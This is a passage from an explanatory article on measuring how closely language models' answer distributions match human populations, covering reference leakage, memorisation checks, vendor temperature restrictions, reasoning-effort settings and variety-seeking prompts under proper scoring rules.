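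Sampling keeps the references on the evaluator's computer, because the evaluator sends only prompts to the provider. Measuring perplexity through an outside service would mean sending the references too. The prompts still leak, and a developer could collect human answers to them and train on the answers. That would bring p closer to q, but perhaps only on the test prompts, so the evaluator should replace some of them each time the test is run.

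To check for memorisation, the evaluator can collect new reference answers to the old prompts from new people in the same population. A model that predicts the population's answers should score about as well on the new references as on the old ones, whereas a model that memorised the old ones will do worse.

### Sampling settings belong to the system

The output distribution p belongs to the whole system that produces the text users receive. That system includes the network's weights, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and the procedure for picking tokens. If each colour is one token, the honest model scores 0.46 at temperature 1, 0.41 at temperature 0.5, and 0.43 at temperature 2. At temperature 0 it always answers blue and scores 0.20, as the collapsed model does.

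Settings can matter more than the choice of model. When Yang and colleagues asked five models for uses for a rope, every model covered more human answers at temperature 1.0 than any of them did at 0.3. The ranking also changed, with Mistral-24B first at 0.3 and Ministral-8B, a model a third of its size, first at 1.0. But the share of outputs within the human range fell from 97% to 92% at the higher temperature.

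Many developers no longer let users choose. Their documentation describes these restrictions:

| Model | Effect of setting a temperature |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Not supported |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Supported only with reasoning turned off |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Users must leave it out, and some values cause an error |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | Any value other than the default causes an error |
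| Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | The service ignores it |

The GPT-6 entries come from OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, which also tells users to stop requesting token probabilities whenever reasoning is on. Reasoning is always on in Astra and 6.1 Sol, so nobody outside the company can compute their perplexity. Claude Fable 5.1 has the same rule as its successor, and AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* states that temperature must be 1.0 or unset. Some older models are more flexible. Claude Sonnet 4.6 evidently still accepts temperature changes, since Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) describe what happens to the watermark in its text when a request makes one.

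Google says its restriction applies to all later Gemini models, and that those models will return an error. That should include Gemini 4 Argon, released in October 2026. Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.5 Flash* says the restriction exists because the models' reasoning works best at the default settings. The older *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* warned that temperatures below 1.0 could cause looping or worse results.

 

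An evaluator who compares Gemini 3.6 Flash at temperatures of 0.2 and 1.0 will get two samples from the same distribution and no error message, and may wrongly conclude that temperature has no effect.

These restrictions rule out the common practice of testing every model at the same temperature. That practice was also less fair than it looked, because training sharpens each model's token probabilities by a different amount before temperature is applied. Testing each closed model at its defaults measures what its users get. Open models still accept any temperature, so an evaluator could tune one to score well, which isn't possible with many closed models. An evaluator who does this should tune on separate prompts and list the default and tuned results separately.

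Reasoning effort is now the main setting left to users. Claude Fable 5.2 defaults to high effort and Claude Opus 5.5 to medium, so a script that doesn't set the effort compares the two at different levels. Evaluators should set it and report it, since more reasoning may change how varied the answers are.

### Prompts that ask for variety

Without a temperature setting, operators mostly have to adjust variety through the prompt. They should be free to do so under a proper score because, if outputs are independent, an instruction such as "avoid the obvious answer" can raise the expected Brier score only by bringing p closer to q. If the instruction makes the collapsed colour model uniform, its score rises from 0.20 to 0.33. If it makes the honest model uniform, the score falls from 0.46 to 0.33. Both changes would look like improvements under a count of distinct answers.

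The operator should use the same instruction for every prompt, fix it before the test, and publish it. The instruction shouldn't contain the target distribution. A model told that "60% of people say blue, 30% red and 10% green" only needs to randomise correctly, which is a different skill from knowing what people say.

Yang and colleagues cite work by Meister and colleagues, who found that models are generally more accurate when they state a population's opinions as percentages than when they reproduce them through sampled answers. An operator could exploit this by having a program ask the model for percentages and then use them to draw one answer at random. This is legitimate if users get the same program and each request makes an independent draw, but the score then measures the program and the model together. A leaderboard should list such a system separately from the plain model, because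 most users will never build one.
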